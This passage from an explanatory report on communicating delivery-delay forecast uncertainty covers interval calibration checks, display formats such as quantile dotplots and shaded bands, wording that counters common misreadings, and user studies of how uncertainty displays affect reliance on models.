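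Grouping also requires more data, because each group needs enough held-out cases of its own, as *pintervals* (2026), a guide to software for prediction intervals, explains. Rounding up to a whole position has a larger effect in small groups. By the formula in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), it can raise the expected coverage of a 90% interval to as much as 93% with 32 held-out cases, but only to 90.3% with 355. Interval widths are also erratic in small groups, because a few unusual orders can determine them.

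The same problem limits how finely a company can check. If a supplier has 10 orders and its true coverage is 90%, the chance that 7 or fewer orders fall inside their intervals is still 7%. Among 50 such suppliers, three or four would look this bad by chance. It is better to pool small suppliers into one group, or to pull each supplier's interval width towards the overall one (a form of shrinkage).

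Grouping orders cannot guarantee coverage for one specific order. Statisticians have proved that such a guarantee requires further assumptions about the data. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that describe conformal intervals as "personalized", but a model can have perfect average coverage while giving every order the same interval.

### Faults that are common in delivery data

The check should count early and late misses separately, because a few very long delays stretch one side of the distribution. *What if?* (Wyrembek, Baryannis and Brintrup, 2024) describes 77,526 orders that three warehouses in maritime engineering placed with 268 suppliers. The standard deviation of the delays exceeded the mean at all three warehouses, and the longest delay was 2,227 days, or about six years. With data like these, an interval that extends equally far in both directions is too long on the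 early side and too short on the late side, though its overall coverage can still be exactly 90%. If 1% of orders arrive before the interval and 9% after it, the risk of a delay beyond the upper end is nearly twice the 5% that a buyer would assume.

Prediction intervals can account for lopsided errors if they are built from a large enough set of errors that records whether each prediction was too high or too low. *A hybrid Graph-based Machine Learning Model for predicting Delivery Times* (2026) describes a case with too little data. Only 98 of an Italian electronics manufacturer's 6,551 order records had valid tracking links. The developers made intervals for travel times by adding and subtracting a percentage, and acknowledged that the real errors may be lopsided and may differ between routes.

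A less visible fault is leaving out orders that haven't arrived yet. Analysts often do this because those orders have no final delay, but it removes the worst recent delays from the data. Suppose 100 orders were due in March. By early April, 80 have arrived, 76 of them inside their intervals, so coverage looks like 95%. If 12 of the remaining 20 then arrive after the upper end of their intervals and 8 arrive inside, the true coverage is 84%. The typical sign is coverage that looks high for the latest month and falls later. The analyst doesn't have to wait for the last delivery, because an open order counts as a miss once the upper end of its interval has passed. The count is final when that date has passed for every order in the group.

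The model must also be trained on open orders, or it will learn that delays are shorter than they are. Survival models can include an open order as "at least 20 days late". *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) extends conformal prediction to cases that are still open on the day of the prediction, using everything recorded about them up to then. This matters for a screen that updates daily, because once an order is 6 days late, its interval should no longer include early delivery.

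After a disruption, past errors no longer show how large new ones will be. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes exchangeability as a statistical version of a stable process, and a port closure ends that stability. If coverage is 90% for 48 weeks and 60% for the 4 weeks after the closure, coverage for the year is still 88%. A weekly chart would show the drop, with most of the misses being orders that arrived later than their intervals allowed. The analyst can then recalculate the intervals from recent orders only, which leaves fewer errors to calculate from, or use a method that widens intervals after recent misses. Either correction comes late when orders take two months to arrive, so for the first few weeks it may be more honest to show a warning instead of an interval.

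Finally, buyers can change the outcome by acting on a prediction. Suppose the model predicts an order will be 12 days late, the buyer pays to expedite it, and it arrives on time. The prediction looks wrong in the records, although it may be the reason the order was on time. A coverage check will show too many orders arriving earlier than their intervals, mostly expedited ones. If the company retrains the model on these records, the model may start to predict that orders with warning signs will arrive on time.

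Wyrembek and colleagues explain why better prediction alone can't solve this. The company sees what happened after the buyer acted, but never what would have happened otherwise. Recording every intervention lets the analyst check the untouched orders separately, but they aren't a fair sample either, because the buyer left them alone for a reason. For a cleaner comparison, the company could take some of the orders for which the fee and the expected saving are about equal and choose at random whether to expedite each one, since either choice costs it little.

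### What a valid interval leaves out

An interval that passes all these checks doesn't show which values inside it are more likely. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways people might fill this gap. Some form their own judgment first and use the range to check it. Others consider only the values inside the range, and may treat them all as equally likely. Preparing for the worst value, which would have meant overspending on order C, is the best strategy only for a very cautious person who knows nothing but the range and its coverage.

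A buyer who assumes that every day in an interval is equally likely can badly misjudge the chance of harm. Order B's 80% interval runs from 1 day early to 12 days late, and its slack is 5 days. Of the 13 days in the interval, 7 lie beyond the slack, so spreading the 80% evenly and adding the 10% above the interval gives a 53% chance of harm. The model's estimate is 29%, because most of the probability lies near the median of 2 days. With a fee of 400 and a loss of 8,000, the fee is worth paying at either estimate, but with a loss of 1,000 it is worth paying only above 40%, so the buyer would wrongly pay it.

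The argument is strongest for unordered options such as medical diagnoses, Hullman and colleagues' main example. Delays have a natural order, and a buyer can at least see whether the slack lies inside the interval. Hullman and colleagues also acknowledge that a range may prompt people to consider more possibilities, and that experiments comparing such sets with other displays have found fairly small differences in people's decisions. The argument therefore supports adding to the interval rather than removing it.

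The most useful additions are the median and the chance of exceeding the slack. The held-out orders can also be used to estimate that chance. Ye, Hijazi and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Distributions for Order Fulfillment Time Forecasting*, add every past error to the new prediction to get a full list of plausible outcomes instead of only the two ends of an interval. For order B, the analyst would count how many of the 99 held-out orders arrived more than 3 days later than predicted, preferably using orders with similar predictions. If 29 did, the chance of exceeding the slack is about 29%.

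This probability needs its own calibration check. If 200 past orders each had a predicted chance of about 30%, about 60 of them should have exceeded their slack, and a count below 47 or above 73 would be unlikely if the model were well calibrated. A model that is perfectly calibrated overall can still underestimate the risk for orders with problems that aren't in its data. For example, among orders with a predicted chance of about 30%, far more than 30% may be late when a sales contact has mentioned a broken machine.

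Some evidence suggests that better-calibrated distributions improve decisions. In a simulation based on data from the Chinese retailer JD.com, Ye and colleagues had software choose a warehouse and carrier for each order. Replacing the original forecast with either of two calibrated ones cut total costs by about 7% and late deliveries from 5.7% of orders to just under 4%. However, the software used the entire distribution for every order, which a buyer looking at an interval on a screen can't do.

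## Showing the uncertainty of one prediction in pictures, numbers and words

After checking its delay model, a company must decide how to show each prediction on the buyer's screen. Order B is a useful test because its uncertainty is large and lopsided. Its median predicted delay is 2 days, its 80% prediction interval runs from 1 day early to 12 days late, and it has a 29% chance of being delayed by more than its 5 days of slack.

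### Six formats for the same order

| Format | What the screen shows for order B | What the buyer can read from it about a delay of more than 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Shaded band | A timeline with a mark at 2 days late and shading from 1 day early to 12 days late | The chance is between 10% and 50% |
| Error bar | A mark at 2 days late with a thin line across the same range | The chance is between 10% and 50% |
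| Stated range | "Median 2 days late; 80% chance of between 1 day early and 12 days late" | The chance is between 10% and 50% |
| Probability of missing the needed date | "29% chance of arriving more than 5 days late" | 29% |
| Cumulative curve | A falling line that gives the chance that the order is still outstanding after each day | 29%, from the height of the line at 5 days |
| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots stacked along the timeline | About 30%, from counting 6 dots |

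The band, the error bar and the stated range all show the same three numbers, but the error bar is the most ambiguous format. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) point out in *When (ish) is My Bus?* that an error bar can stand for a standard deviation, a standard error or a 95% confidence interval, so a buyer has to find out which one it shows.

The style of shading seems to matter less than the label. Karagappa, Kaur Betz and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions*, asked 94 people to estimate probabilities from forecast charts in five styles. Colored markers with no shaded area did worst, and the other four styles did not differ significantly from one another. In a second study of 31 people from health authorities, medicine and neuroscience, participants said in about a third of the tasks that they lacked the information to make the estimate. Some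 wanted to know how the shaded range related to a probability, and others wanted to know how the model worked.

A single probability answers the buyer's question exactly, but only for one date. If production moves the needed date back by three days, the 29% no longer applies and the buyer needs a new figure. The cumulative curve covers every date. For order B it stands at 75% on the due date, 50% after 2 days, 29% after 5 days, 18% after 8 days and 10% after 12 days. But few people have seen such a curve before. Kay and colleagues cite earlier research in which people needed training to use cumulative curves and had trouble finding the average on them, because no visible feature such as a peak marks it.

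### How to build and read a quantile dotplot

A quantile dotplot replaces a smooth probability curve with a small number of equally likely outcomes. For order B, a plot with 20 dots takes three steps:

1. Divide the total probability into 20 slices of 5%.
2. Find the delay in the middle of each slice, which means the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th. For order B these delays run from 1.6 days early to 24.7 days late.
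3. Put a dot at each delay on the timeline, and stack the dots that fall close together.

Drawing 20 outcomes at random would be simpler, but the plot would then look different each time the buyer opened it. Evenly spaced percentiles always give the same picture. Turned on its side, with the dots grouped into two-day steps, the plot for order B looks like this:

| Delay | Dots (5% each) |
|---|---|
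| 3 to 1 days early | ●● |
| 1 day early to 1 day late | ●●●●●● |
| 1 to 3 days late | ●●●● |
| 3 to 5 days late | ●● |
| 5 to 7 days late | ●● |
| 7 to 9 days late | ● |
| 9 to 11 days late | ● |
| 11 to 13 days late | |
| 13 to 15 days late | ● |
| More than 15 days late | ● |

Six of the 20 dots lie beyond the 5 days of slack, so the chance of harm is about 30%. The fee is worth paying if that chance is above 5%, or one dot, so the buyer can see without arithmetic that this order is far past the threshold. If the planners want a 90% chance of having the parts in time, they can count in from the late end of the same plot and set an allowance that leaves two dots beyond it. The second and third dots from the end are at 14.3 and 10.3 days, so an allowance of about 12 days is right.

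The number of dots limits how small a risk the plot can show. Order A has a 0.5% chance of exceeding its slack, so its plot would have no dots beyond the slack, and the buyer could tell only that the risk is less than about 2.5%. That is enough here because the fee for order A is worth paying only if the risk is above 4%. With 50 dots of 2% each, order B would have 14 dots beyond its slack, or 28%. For thresholds around 1%, printing the probability is better.

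### The bus-arrival experiments

Kay and colleagues designed the quantile dotplot for people waiting for a bus, whose problem is much like the buyer's. An app such as OneBusAway predicts one arrival time, and the rider has to decide whether there is time to get a coffee. The researchers surveyed 172 OneBusAway users, then tested four plots on 541 people, most of whom used the app. Participants estimated probabilities such as the chance that a bus would come within ten minutes.

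Kay and colleagues cared most about how consistent people's estimates were, since people can learn to correct for a steady bias but not for random error. When the true probability was 50%, estimates typically varied by about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 points with a smooth curve, 13 points with 100 dots and 16 points with 50 thin stripes. The improvement from a smooth curve to 20 dots is modest, a factor of about 1.15. Kay and colleagues think people can recognize groups of up to about five dots without counting, but with 100 dots they give up counting and judge the area, as they would with a smooth curve.

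People were also more confident in their estimates with 20 dots (81 out of 100, compared with 73 for the next best plot). More confident people tended to be more accurate, but only with 20 dots, and the link was weak. People found the dots less visually appealing than the smooth curve (43 out of 100, compared with 66). A few did not want to see uncertainty at all, and five feared that if they saw it, they would have to take the blame for a missed bus.

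One of their design decisions applies to a table of purchase orders. An early version showed the predicted time in its own column at the right edge of the screen, away from the plot. The researchers concluded that users could read the number there and pay too little attention to the uncertainty, so they moved the number onto the plot. A "predicted delay" column with a separate chart that opens on a click would probably have the same weakness.

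Reading a probability precisely is useful only if it leads to a better decision. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested this with 408 people recruited online, who each chose when to arrive at a bus stop 40 times and saw the outcome after each choice. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins per minute watching television at home and 14 per minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 per minute waiting at the stop. The coins became a cash bonus. To remove luck from the scores, the researchers calculated the average payoff of each choice over many repetitions and divided it by the highest average possible.

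By the last round, participants with 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than those who saw only a predicted time. Their decisions also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3 points, compared with about 7 for those who saw no uncertainty. Cumulative curves did nearly as well, and 20-dot plots came third. Interval plots ranked above only two of the other nine displays, although the differences between formats with adjacent ranks were small.

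Three displays used only text, and how well they worked depended on which probability they stated. Telling people that the bus had a 60% or 99% chance of arriving at a certain time or later worked nearly as well as the 20-dot plot. Stating an 85% chance worked little better than showing no uncertainty, and people who saw it hardly improved with practice. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may read 85% and 99% as the same "high chance". They also warn that 60% and 99% will not always work better, because no single range suits every balance of costs.

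Fernandes and colleagues also removed the real app's label showing how late each bus is running compared with the timetable. In pilot tests, some participants treated the "late" label as a measure of uncertainty and adjusted their decisions, although the predictions already took the lateness into account. A red "confirmed late" tag beside a prediction on a purchasing screen could easily cause the same mistake. If the model already uses the date the supplier confirmed the order, the tag could lead the buyer to count the late confirmation twice.

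These participants practiced one kind of decision 40 times in about ten minutes and saw the result of each choice at once, whereas a buyer may wait two months for an order to arrive. The 5-point gain shows what people can learn to do with a dotplot, but a buyer may take much longer to learn it.

### Why another pair of experiments found no best format

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) found that the format used to show uncertainty made no meaningful difference. Their participants read descriptions of people and chose between two answers, such as whether a student would pass or fail a course. In the first experiment, 445 people received either no AI help, an AI model's prediction, or a prediction with its uncertainty. The prediction made people much more accurate. Adding the uncertainty improved accuracy slightly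 more, but this gain barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

The second experiment tested four displays of uncertainty on 600 people. Each display showed either a single probability or a spread of probabilities, using either a needle on a dial or dots. The researchers had predicted that the spread would work better than a single number, and that dots would show the spread better than a needle. The results supported neither prediction, and the differences were close to zero.

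The different decisions participants faced may help explain why the two sets of results differ. A bus rider chooses a time, and the best time depends on the whole range of possible arrivals and on how much the rider loses by waiting. Participants in the experiments by Marusich and colleagues chose between two answers, and both kinds of mistake counted equally, so they only needed to know which answer was more likely. The AI's prediction already gave them that. They had no information that the AI lacked, so they had little reason to disagree with it. Only 34 of the 600 participants were more accurate than the predictions they received.

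The dots also meant different things. In the bus plots, each dot is a possible arrival time, so counting the dots past a line gives the chance of missing the bus. Marusich and colleagues altered each case slightly 100 times and plotted how much the model's probability changed. Those dots show how stable the probability is, and counting them doesn't answer any question the participants had to decide.

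The scoring used by Marusich and colleagues also made small differences harder to find. They counted correct answers, so a sensible choice that turned out badly counted as an error, whereas Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its average payoff. Marusich and colleagues also used the true answers to ensure that the uncertainty information was of high quality. A company can't do this with orders that have not arrived, so even the small gain in their first experiment may be larger than a company would see.

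A printed "29%" is therefore probably as good as a plot for the buyer's yes-or-no decision about the fee. A dotplot or cumulative curve is more likely to help the planners, because they have to choose a number of days, as the bus riders chose a time.

### Hospital staff and a 95% band

The participants in all these experiments were mostly members of the public. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a shaded band on people who plan professionally. They built a scheduling tool that forecast how much care a hospital ward would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Sixteen hospital staff tried it, including 12 ward managers or their assistants and 4 nurses.

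Each person used three versions of the forecast chart. One had only a line. Another added a band for the 95% prediction interval, with a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A third added a comparison of last month's forecasts with what happened. The researchers asked which days in an 11-day period fitted a description, and scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when people name wrong days or miss right ones.

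| Question | Line only | With band | With band and past results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the demand forecast least uncertain? | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions (out of 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

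Participants nearly always found the days that needed action, but the tool highlighted those days, so the high score mainly shows that they could read a highlight. They did badly on the two questions about uncertainty. Many looked for the day when the band was highest or lowest, rather than widest or narrowest, and the explanatory note did not correct this mistake. Showing past results helped participants find more of the days with the most uncertain absence forecast. Their score for finding the least uncertain demand forecast fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

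The drop in confidence from 5.00 to 3.94 was statistically significant. Lower confidence can be appropriate, because people should be less sure of a plan that depends on an uncertain forecast. But the band did not improve people's answers to the other questions, and more confident people did not perform better or worse. The researchers had drawn the bands by hand to suit the questions, so there is no way to tell how much confidence in the forecasts was justified.

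Some participants did not see how to use the band. Of 44 comments about the band or its explanation, 23 were negative and 5 were positive. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" An experienced planner saw little use in a program reporting that its forecast was uncertain, while another participant thought the band would help beginners. The band made sense to people when they could connect it to an action, such as keeping spare staff for a day when absences were hard to predict. Nine of the 16 participants wanted to know why the forecast looked as it did.

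In the second half of the study, the tool suggested six changes to a schedule, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Participants liked the reasons but accepted about as many suggestions with them (4.50) as without (4.44), and their confidence hardly changed. Eye-tracking glasses showed that with reasons, they spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share on the schedule. The researchers suspect that people took the reason as reassurance and checked less for themselves. A reason such as "late because of port congestion" might also lead a buyer to check less.

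This study included 16 people from one hospital, so it can't settle how well planners in general read bands. It also tested whether they could find the widest band, which planners rarely need to do because it isn't a staffing decision. But it shows that professional experience and a help button are not enough to make people read a band correctly. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend showing a worked example, attaching a suggested action to the uncertainty, and considering simpler displays, such as a written warning when uncertainty passes a threshold. For order B, the warning could be "Hard to predict: allow 12 days if a shortage would stop the line."

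### Common misreadings and wording that counters them

Some people mistake the two ends of a range for two separate predictions. Fernandes and colleagues describe this error in weather forecasts, where people read the lower end of the range for the day's high temperature as the temperature that night. A buyer could read "1 day early to 12 days late" as a delivery window the supplier has agreed to, or as a sign that the shipment will arrive in parts. Several of the hospital staff could not tell the band from the forecast line it surrounded.

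People also treat the ends of an interval as the border between right and wrong. In one experiment in *The boundary effect* (Teigen, Løhre and Hohle, 2018), 248 people read two forecasts of how far a flood would spread. One geologist gave a 50% chance of 4 to 7 km, and the other gave a 90% chance of 2 to 9 km. Both forecasts could come from the same set of probabilities. When the water reached 9 km, the edge of the wide interval, people rated the wide forecast 6.2 out of 7 for correctness, as high as for an outcome nearer the middle. They rated the narrow forecast 2.8, although half of all outcomes should fall outside a 50% interval.

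If a company has 200 open orders and well-calibrated 80% intervals, about 40 orders will arrive outside their intervals. A buyer who counts each of these as a mistake will soon think the model is broken. Wording can reduce this problem. When Teigen and colleagues described the upper end of an interval as a value that "can" occur, people accepted outcomes beyond it as consistent with the forecast.

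Treating the ends of an interval as borders also affects decisions. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, describe earlier research in which people were more cautious when a forecast came with a 95% interval than with a 50% interval, probably because they acted whenever the band crossed the danger line. Suppose order B had 8 days of slack. The chance of harm would be 18% whichever interval the screen showed, but the 80% interval would extend past 8 days late and the 50% interval, from 0 to about 6 days late, would not. A designer who switches from the 80% to the 50% interval to make the screen tidier may therefore change how many orders the buyer expedites.

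Readers can also mistake a wide band for a sign of a severe problem. The US National Hurricane Center draws a cone on its maps to show where a storm may go, and the cone widens because later positions are harder to predict. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) reports that people think the storm is growing, even after training. Drawing many separate possible paths removes this error, perhaps because there is no single outline to mistake for the storm. A dotplot has the same advantage over a band.

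In their first experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 1,200 Californians different charts of COVID-19 deaths and measured how much risk people felt before and after. Average risk ratings on a 7-point scale rose from 4.00 to 4.09 after people saw a 95% interval, and fell from 3.97 to 3.94 after they saw a 50% interval. These shifts are small, but the intervals showed the same forecasts and differed only in width.

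With order B, each misreading calls for a different sentence beside the picture:

| Misreading | What the buyer might conclude | Wording that counters it |
|---|---|---|
| The interval is a plan or an agreed window | "The supplier has promised to deliver between those dates." | "One delivery, date uncertain. It is as likely to come before 2 days late as after." |
| The ends are hard limits | "At worst it will be 12 days late." | "About 1 in 10 orders like this arrive more than 12 days late." |
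| A wide band means a severe delay | "This is the latest of the three orders." | "Hard to predict, and may be on time. 29% chance of missing the production date." |
| The highest point marks the most uncertainty | "The order with the latest predicted date is the least certain." | "The range for this order is 13 days wide. For orders A and C it is 4 days." |

These sentences apply the research to purchase orders, and a company should try them on its own buyers before relying on them. Each has the advantage of giving the answer for the order on the screen, whereas the hospital tool's explanatory note described bands in general and appeared when people clicked a button. Showing all four would bring back the clutter that the hospital staff complained about. For order B, the most important are the chance of missing the production date and the reminder that some orders arrive after the upper end.

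### "Likely", "unlikely" and "low confidence"

Many screens replace numbers with words to save space or seem friendlier. Decades of research show that people attach very different probabilities to the same word, and that its meaning shifts with the context (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021, *Uncertain About Uncertainty*). One buyer may read "likely" as 55% and another as 90%.

Even a word that everyone understood the same way could mislead, because it leaves out what is at stake. A 29% chance of harm is "unlikely" in ordinary usage, but the fee for order B is worth paying whenever the chance is above 5%. A buyer who reads "unlikely to miss the production date" will probably not pay it. If a screen uses words, it should show the number beside them.

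Frequencies such as "29 in 100" are sometimes clearer than percentages, mainly when people have to combine several probabilities. Padilla, Powell and colleagues describe a study in which the share of gynecologists who correctly judged the chance that a patient had breast cancer after a positive test rose from 21% to 87% after they learned to convert the percentages into frequencies. The benefit seems smaller for a single probability, as in LeClerc's road-salting experiment.

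People combine forecasts differently when they are given in words rather than numbers. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that when two advisers each gave a 60% chance, people tended to average them and stay near 60%. When both advisers called an event "likely", people tended to conclude that it was very likely. That conclusion can be right if the advisers have separate evidence, as a delay model and a sales contact who has seen the broken machine would, but it is wrong if the second opinion repeats the first. A buyer who sees "likely late" on the order page, in the morning email and in a colleague's message may become nearly certain of a delay, even though all three repeat the same prediction.

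Some forecasts include a verbal rating of how much the experts trust the forecast. Padilla, Powell and colleagues showed people a quantile dotplot of the night's possible low temperatures, along with the forecaster's confidence, described as low, medium or high. People made more cautious decisions when the forecaster's confidence was low. The researchers recommend adding such ratings whenever possible.

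Fygenson and colleagues, however, found that a "low confidence" caption made decisions worse. In their first experiment, 296 people saw a wind forecast with a 50% band and decided whether to switch off an electrical circuit to prevent a wildfire. Given the rewards and penalties, switching off was the better choice when the chance of dangerous wind was above 35%. The "low confidence" caption made people switch off more often when the chance was 25%, and less often when it was 50% or 75%. The caption was unrelated to how often dangerous wind occurred, so each of these shifts was away from the better choice. A "high confidence" caption mostly made no difference.

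The result suggests that people shown "low confidence" become less sure what to do, rather than simply more careful. A purchasing screen should therefore use this label only for doubts the interval doesn't already include, and should give the reason, such as "The model has not seen an order from this factory before." If the interval is already wide because the supplier has delivered only three times, a "low confidence" label would count that lack of data twice.

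Color is a risky substitute for these words. In a second experiment by Fygenson and colleagues, with 314 people, red, yellow and green symbols for low, medium and high confidence affected decisions about as much as text did. But people associated the colored symbols with danger far more than the blurred or faded ones. On the buyer's screen, a red mark for "uncertain" beside order B would look the same as a red mark for "very late".

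### When an AI assistant reports the forecast

A buyer may ask an AI assistant "Will order B be on time?" instead of opening the chart. The assistant then has to put the prediction into words, and small changes in wording can affect how people use it. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional search engine that used a language model. When its answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with them less often and were more accurate overall, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

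A hedge like this suits an answer that may be false. A delay prediction is uncertain in two ways. The assistant may have looked up the wrong order or misunderstood the question, and even if it made no mistake, the delivery date is still uncertain. "I'm not sure, but order B might be late" mixes the two and leaves out the probability that the buyer needs. A better answer is "The delay model gives order B a 29% chance of arriving more than 5 days late. The fee is worth paying if that chance is above 5%." If the assistant is unsure which order the buyer meant, it should ask or say so in a separate sentence.

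The length of an explanation can also mislead people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct. The models in that study are now old, but the effect of length may well persist with newer ones because it depends on how readers respond. An assistant that adds three paragraphs about port congestion to the 29% could make the prediction seem more certain without adding any evidence.

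Conversation does have one advantage over a fixed display, which is that the buyer can ask about a different date. If production has moved and order B can now be 8 days late, the correct answer is 18%. The assistant can give that answer only if it has all the model's probabilities. With only the 80% interval, it would have to guess, and the buyer would have no chart to check the guess against.

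## What showing uncertainty does to reliance

A buyer can read an interval correctly and still follow the model too much or too little. Showing uncertainty may shift reliance, so that the buyer follows the model more, or less, on every order. It may also calibrate reliance, so that the buyer follows the model more on orders where the model is the more accurate of the two, and less on the others. (This is a separate matter from whether the predictions themselves are calibrated.)

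Suppose that for half of the orders the model is exactly right and the buyer's first guess is 6 days off, and for the other half the buyer is right and the model is 6 days off. Three screens might produce these results:

| Screen | Weight of advice when the model is right | Weight of advice when the buyer is right | Average weight | Average error of the final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 days |
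| Shifts reliance upward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 days |
| Calibrates reliance | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 days |

The screen that calibrates reliance cuts the error by 40% without changing the average weight, so a study that reported only average reliance would miss the improvement. The screen that shifts reliance raises the average weight without changing the error. Shifting reliance can still help people who rely too little on a good model. If the model were right for 70% of the orders, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the average error from 3.0 to about 2.8 days.

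### Intervals do not put people off

Advisers sometimes hide uncertainty because they expect it to reduce their influence. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) tested this in 12 studies with 17,615 people. Participants forecast sports results, deaths from COVID-19 or other people's preferences. They then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser, alone or with an interval. The paper calls these confidence intervals, but nearly all of them are ranges for a single future outcome. In most of the studies, participants chose whether their own forecast or the adviser's would determine their bonus.

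In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small. In the largest study, with 3,842 people, participants chose the model's forecast 33.1% of the time with an interval and 30.4% without. In the one study that varied the interval's width, the width made no difference. People chose the adviser's guess 34.8% of the time without an interval, 40.6% with a 75% interval and 40.8% with a 95% interval. They also rated the same guess as more accurate when it came with an interval, which suggests they took the interval as a sign of competence.

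Relying more on the advice was usually an improvement in these studies. Where the researchers had designed the advice to be good, it was more accurate on average than the participants, who mostly kept their own forecasts. But this was an overall increase in reliance, and the evidence that intervals also helped participants judge when to rely on the advice is much weaker.

In one study of baseball forecasts, some participants received good advice and others received random advice. Those given good advice chose it about 8 percentage points more often than those given random advice, so participants could partly tell the two apart. Adding an interval had about the same effect in both groups, but that effect was only 2.3 points and not statistically significant, so this comparison alone proves little. Another baseball study gave all 1,233 participants random advice that was worse on average than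 their own forecasts. Adding an interval raised the share of forecasts in which they followed the advice from 31.1% to 35.4%.

One way an interval can calibrate reliance is by letting people check their first guess against it. In the COVID-19 study, participants whose first guess lay outside the model's interval gave the model a weight of 0.56 if they saw the interval and 0.49 if they didn't. Among those whose guess lay inside, the weights were 0.37 with the interval and 0.43 without it. If the interval is valid, a guess far outside it is probably wrong, so the first group was right to rely on the model more. With the random baseball advice, however, the same check misled people. Among those whose guesses lay outside the interval, seeing it raised the share who followed the advice from 45.8% to 58.8%. A buyer's screen will mislead people in the same way if nobody has checked how often its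 intervals contain the true value.

The effect may also depend on the reader. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. This difference disappeared when the situation was highly certain.

### A display that lowered reliance

*Should I Follow this Model?* (Leffrang and Müller, 2021) found that one way of showing uncertainty made people follow a model less. In the study, 79 students forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead. They made a first forecast from a chart, saw a model's forecast and could then revise their own. The model's forecast appeared as a single line, a line with a shaded 95% band, or an ensemble display, which drew 20 other possible paths around the most probable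 one. Each student saw a random mix of the three formats across different countries.

The band made no significant difference compared with the single line. With the ensemble display, students moved less towards the model and finished further from it. The researchers analyzed logarithms of these distances, and converting their estimates back gives a final gap about 45% larger than with the single line and movement less than half as large. The movement estimate is less reliable because some students didn't move at all. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny amount to each movement, which can give those students a large influence on the result.

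Relying less on the model probably made a typical forecast worse, because the model's median error was 10.9, compared with 17.7 for the students' first forecasts. But the model also made a few very large errors, and the mean errors were nearly equal (33.2 for the model and 31.5 for the students). So the students had some reason for caution, although nothing suggests they could tell which of the model's forecasts would be far off.

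This result complicates the case for drawing many separate paths, which helps people avoid misreading a hurricane forecast. A display can make uncertainty easier to understand and still lead people to rely less on a model that usually forecasts better than they do. Lower reliance isn't always harmful, since users of the hedging search engine agreed with it less and were more accurate. But people might have done better to rely more on the model that forecast bed numbers.

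Leffrang and Müller (*Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, 2025) again compared a single line, a 95% prediction interval and an ensemble plot in a later experiment with 239 people. They found a U-shaped relation between the display and forecasting performance, and emphasized the benefits of the prediction interval. A labelled band therefore seems a safer default than a bundle of lines for a delay forecast drawn over time. Neither experiment tested quantile dotplots.

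### What a wider interval does

The studies discussed so far compared showing an interval with not showing one. Every order on the buyer's screen has an interval, but the widths vary. In *Balancing the Unknown*, Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025) studied how people respond to intervals of different widths. In two experiments, participants estimated house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the typical income in the area. They then saw an AI system's prediction interval, with or without a single price, and gave a final estimate. Because some participants saw no single price, the researchers measured the weight of advice as how far participants moved their estimates towards the middle of the interval.

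In the first experiment, 80 people each priced 12 houses with advice from an AI, whose estimates came with intervals of between ±3% and ±90%. The researchers had simulated the advice so that wider intervals went with larger errors. The AI's estimate was about 2% away from the true price when the interval was narrowest and about 68% away when it was widest. On average, people gave less weight to advice with a wide interval, which made sense given these errors.

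People also changed their first guess much less when it already lay inside the interval. For the narrowest intervals, this reduced the weight of advice by about 0.57. The width of the interval hardly mattered when the first guess lay inside it.

In the second experiment, another 80 people each priced 16 apartments. Half of the people also saw separate ratings, from "very low" to "very high", for how much of the uncertainty came from variation in prices and how much from gaps in the AI's knowledge. Among these people, the average weight of advice fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. In the most uncertain cases the median weight was 0, so people ignored the advice in at least half of those answers.

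Part of this fall has a mechanical cause, because a wide interval is more likely to contain a person's first guess. The researchers' statistical model makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| | Both ratings very low | Both ratings very high |
|---|---|---|
| First guess outside the interval | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| First guess inside the interval | 0.44 | 0.13 |

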